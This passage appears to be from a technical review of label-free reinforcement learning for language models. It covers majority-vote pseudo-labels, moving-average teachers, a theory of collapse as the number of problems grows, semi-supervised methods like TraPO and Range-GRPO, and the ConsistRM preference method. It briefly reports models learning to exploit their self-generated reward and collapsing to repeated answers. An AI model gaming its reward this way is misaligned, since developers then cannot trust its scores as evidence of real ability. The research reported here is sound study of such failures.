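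The large gains over the untrained models overstate how much mathematics the models learned. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 72.4% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only 27.8% of GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. It could presumably already solve many more GSM8K problems than that, and a plausible explanation for the gain is that training taught it to present its final answer properly. After training with the averaged teacher and DAPO-14k, it scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% with the answer key. On the much harder AIME24, it scored 16.4% with the teacher and 24.6% with the answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) considers it unsettled when training without labels works, and notes that gains can also come from spurious rewards or from test problems already in a model's training data.

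In two ablations on MATH, more than half of the rephrasing version's improvement came from having more wordings to train on. Ordinary majority voting on both wordings, without exchanging labels, raised Qwen3-8B's average from 58.6 to 59.8, and exchanging the labels raised it to 60.3. For Llama, the figures were 38.8, 40.0 and 40.9. These averages do not measure stability, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main benefit of exchanging labels.

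Training works better when the teacher keeps changing. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3 on DAPO-14k with a moving-average teacher and 58.5 with a frozen one. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose steadily with the moving average but stayed nearly flat with the frozen teacher.

### Pooling the votes

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a moving-average copy, but pools the copy's votes with the current model's. The current model generates 24 of the 32 solutions to each problem, and the copy generates the other eight. The method then discards solutions with unusually low entropy, meaning those in which the model concentrated its probability on very few options for each word. The cut-off is Q₁ − 0.75 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the group's entropies. With quartiles of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, it discards solutions below 0.25.

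Training Qwen3-4B on MATH with SRT raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 61.5% to a peak of 79.2%, but accuracy then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. A developer could stop at the peak only by checking accuracy against real answers. Sampling more solutions slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Peak accuracy was 75.2% with 16 solutions per problem, 79.2% with 64, and 76.2% with 128.

M-GRPO ended at 79.75%, barely above SRT's peak, so its contribution is stability rather than a better model. The filter seems to have added little on this benchmark, since a row labelled SRT that appears to be M-GRPO without the filter shows 79.70%.

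The copy has less influence here than the teacher in *Co-rewarding*. It can affect the vote only while the current model's solutions still disagree. If all 24 agree, the copy's eight cannot outvote them, even after the filter removes up to a quarter of the 32 solutions.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

The theory for a single problem does not explain why a model would give the same answer to different problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, but that models consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes both the repeated answers and the effect of the number of problems to the fact that all the problems train the same network.

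In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the network gives + with probability p. With three samples per problem, the average push towards + from majority voting is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so on each problem the model moves towards the answer it is already more likely to give.

Two problems with p = 0.60 and p = 0.40 have pushes of 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance adds a small bias towards + on both, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.45, and the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is now positive, which strengthens the bias. If the network is already confident, the sum works against the bias. For example, the same bias moves probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.92 and 0.12, with pushes of 0.062 and −0.080. The sum switches from strengthening the bias to opposing it when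 the favoured answer reaches a probability of 0.79.

The outcome depends on which process is faster. Let z_i = ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)) be problem i's preference for +, N the number of problems and η the step size. Then

rate of change of z_i = (η/N) × F(z_i) + ηλ² × average of F over all problems

The first term is what problem i learns from its own votes, which make up only one part in N of the training. The second is the effect of parameters that all the problems share, such as a general tendency to answer 0, and λ measures how strongly they affect each problem. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, and a shared bias has more time to grow. Collapse follows once N exceeds roughly

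N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, a is the initial strength of each problem's preference, and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096.

In simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the favoured answer, the formula gives a threshold of about 500 problems, close to the 536 that Ding found by simulation. At an initial probability of 73%, the threshold rises to about 4,500. If the initial probability is above 79% for every problem, the simulated model never collapses.

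Ding then trained a small transformer to judge which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. Collapse was more common when there were more problems or when the starting model was less confident. A version in which no parameter could shift all the answers together never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back made it collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The numerical threshold is less reliable for real networks. A simulation calibrated on each initial network predicted the usual outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

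Rewarding the transformer for an even mix of answers across each batch kept it from giving the same answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

### A few answer keys among many problems

A small number of known answers can guide training that otherwise relies on votes. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewarded correctness on labelled problems and agreement on unlabelled ones. Simply mixing the two helped little, so they looked for a way to choose the unlabelled problems on which agreement could be trusted.

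TraPO tracks each problem's pass rate during training, which is the share of solutions that are correct if the problem is labelled, or that match the majority vote if it is unlabelled. The method first trains on labelled problems alone. It then adds the unlabelled problems whose pass rates have changed most like those of the labelled ones, measured by cosine similarity.

Suppose the average pass rate on labelled problems has gone from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.7. An unlabelled problem with rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.997. One that stayed at 0.9 gets 0.90, and one that fell from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3 gets 0.69. The measure does not depend on whether the majority answer is right, so a wrong answer that gains support at the usual rate also passes.

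In practice, similarity predicted accuracy. When the researchers used the hidden answers to compute true pass rates, accuracy was over 40 points higher on the most similar tenth of problems than on the least similar tenth. The relationship was still strong when they used pass rates based on votes, which are the only ones available in real use.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

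| Training data | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best label-free reward | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | Answer key | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | Answer key | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | Answer key | 45.5% |

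Training on 1,000 problems with known answers worked better than training on 45,000 problems without them. TraPO is best known for matching the results of training on 45,000 labels with less than a tenth of them. But training on 4,000 labels alone already comes within 2.4 points of that level, so TraPO had only a small gap to close. The model trained on 45,000 labels also beat TraPO on AIME 2024 (25.1% against 24.3%) and AMC (62.0% against 60.0%), although the abstract claims that TraPO won on every benchmark.

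Labels also helped with stability. On Llama-3.1-8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, get rewards for unlabelled problems from a separate judge model instead of a vote. Labelled answers show how far the judge's estimates tend to be from the true reward, and the method uses these errors to turn each estimate into a range meant to contain the true reward 90% of the time. It then compares the answers in a group pairwise, giving less weight to comparisons between wide ranges:

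A_i = (1/G) × sum over the other answers j of (c_i − c_j) × λ/(h_i + h_j + λ)

where G is the number of answers, c is the midpoint of a range, h is half its width, and λ is a constant, here 1.

This weighting can make training reinforce an answer it would otherwise discourage. In one example from the paper, a correct answer had a range from 0.48 to 1, with a midpoint just below the group's average. Its advantage is −0.002 using midpoints alone and +0.003 using the weighted comparison. Both are tiny next to the group's one wrong answer, whose advantage using midpoints is −0.68, so the reversal would hardly have mattered in this example.

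The main test used 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from other subjects.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple mixture | 38.6% | 51.9% |
| TraPO, rerun by Lee and colleagues | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| TraPO, as first published | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| Labels for all the questions | 41.9% | 57.8% |

Range-GRPO beats both the published TraPO result and the rerun on mathematics. On other subjects, it leads the rerun by 3.7 points but has no lead over the published result.

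### Agreement about preferences

Success on mathematics is only weak evidence that agreement can replace human preferences. Wrong answers to a calculation are usually scattered, but a comparison of two responses has only one possible wrong verdict, so a majority is weaker evidence of correctness. If a model judged a pair eight times at random, at least six of the verdicts would agree 29% of the time. Agreement can also come from a bias that affects every verdict, such as a preference for longer answers, and more votes do not remove it.

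Ding's two-answer model fits preferences more closely than mathematics because every pair has the same two possible verdicts. A general tendency to choose the first answer could therefore spread across the whole dataset.

People also disagree for good reasons. If 70% of them prefer answer A, majority voting treats A as correct and trains the model to choose it every time, which discards the information about the size of the reward gap.

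*ConsistRM* tests the idea on preferences directly. It trains a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. For each pair, the model writes eight critiques. A verdict for the second answer counts as +1 and one for the first as −1, and the pseudo-label is

ŷ = sign(average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels)

Suppose three of the eight critiques now favour the second answer and five favour the first, for an average of −0.25. If both earlier labels favoured the second answer, their average is +1. The two averages add up to +0.75, so the label still favours the second answer even though most of the current critiques favour the first. Unlike temporal ensembling, the method gives old and recent labels equal weight.

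The formula makes labels hard to change. A pair with the same label in every earlier round keeps it unless all eight critiques contradict it, and even then the total is zero and the pair receives no reward in that round. This protects correct labels from passing fluctuations, but it also preserves early mistakes. The labels' agreement with human labels still rose from 80.25% to 91.5% over 320 training steps.

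A critique earns 1 if its verdict matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it does not. A second reward adds 0.1 for critiques with matching verdicts whose text is most similar to the other critiques of the same pair, as measured with a separate text-embedding model. This bonus is meant to favour stable reasons as well as stable verdicts.

The table gives average accuracy on five reward-model benchmarks.

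| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Labels stable over time | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Stable labels and critique reward | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Stable labels alone did about as well as human ones. The full method did better, but the comparison does not include human labels combined with the critique reward, which could do better still. The critique reward also seems to depend on stable labels. When the researchers used the critique reward with labels from the current vote alone, Qwen3-8B scored 70.4, lower than with majority voting and slightly lower than with no training.

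*ConsistRM* also made verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. On RewardBench, the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% after training on human labels. This is evidence that the model did not collapse into always choosing the first answer.

One of the five benchmarks, PPE, uses human votes between chatbots, which makes it the most direct test of whether the method learns what people prefer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on it rose from 63.8% to 67.7%, compared with 65.4% after training on human labels. The lead over human labels was smaller for the 4B and 14B models (0.4 and 1.4 points), and Llama-3.1-8B scored one point lower than it did with human labels.

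The method did use some human judgements, although the paper describes it as free of them. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and the researchers removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. This concentrated training on pairs the model did not yet judge correctly every time. A developer without the labels could remove all the unanimous pairs, but would also lose those on which the model was unanimously wrong.
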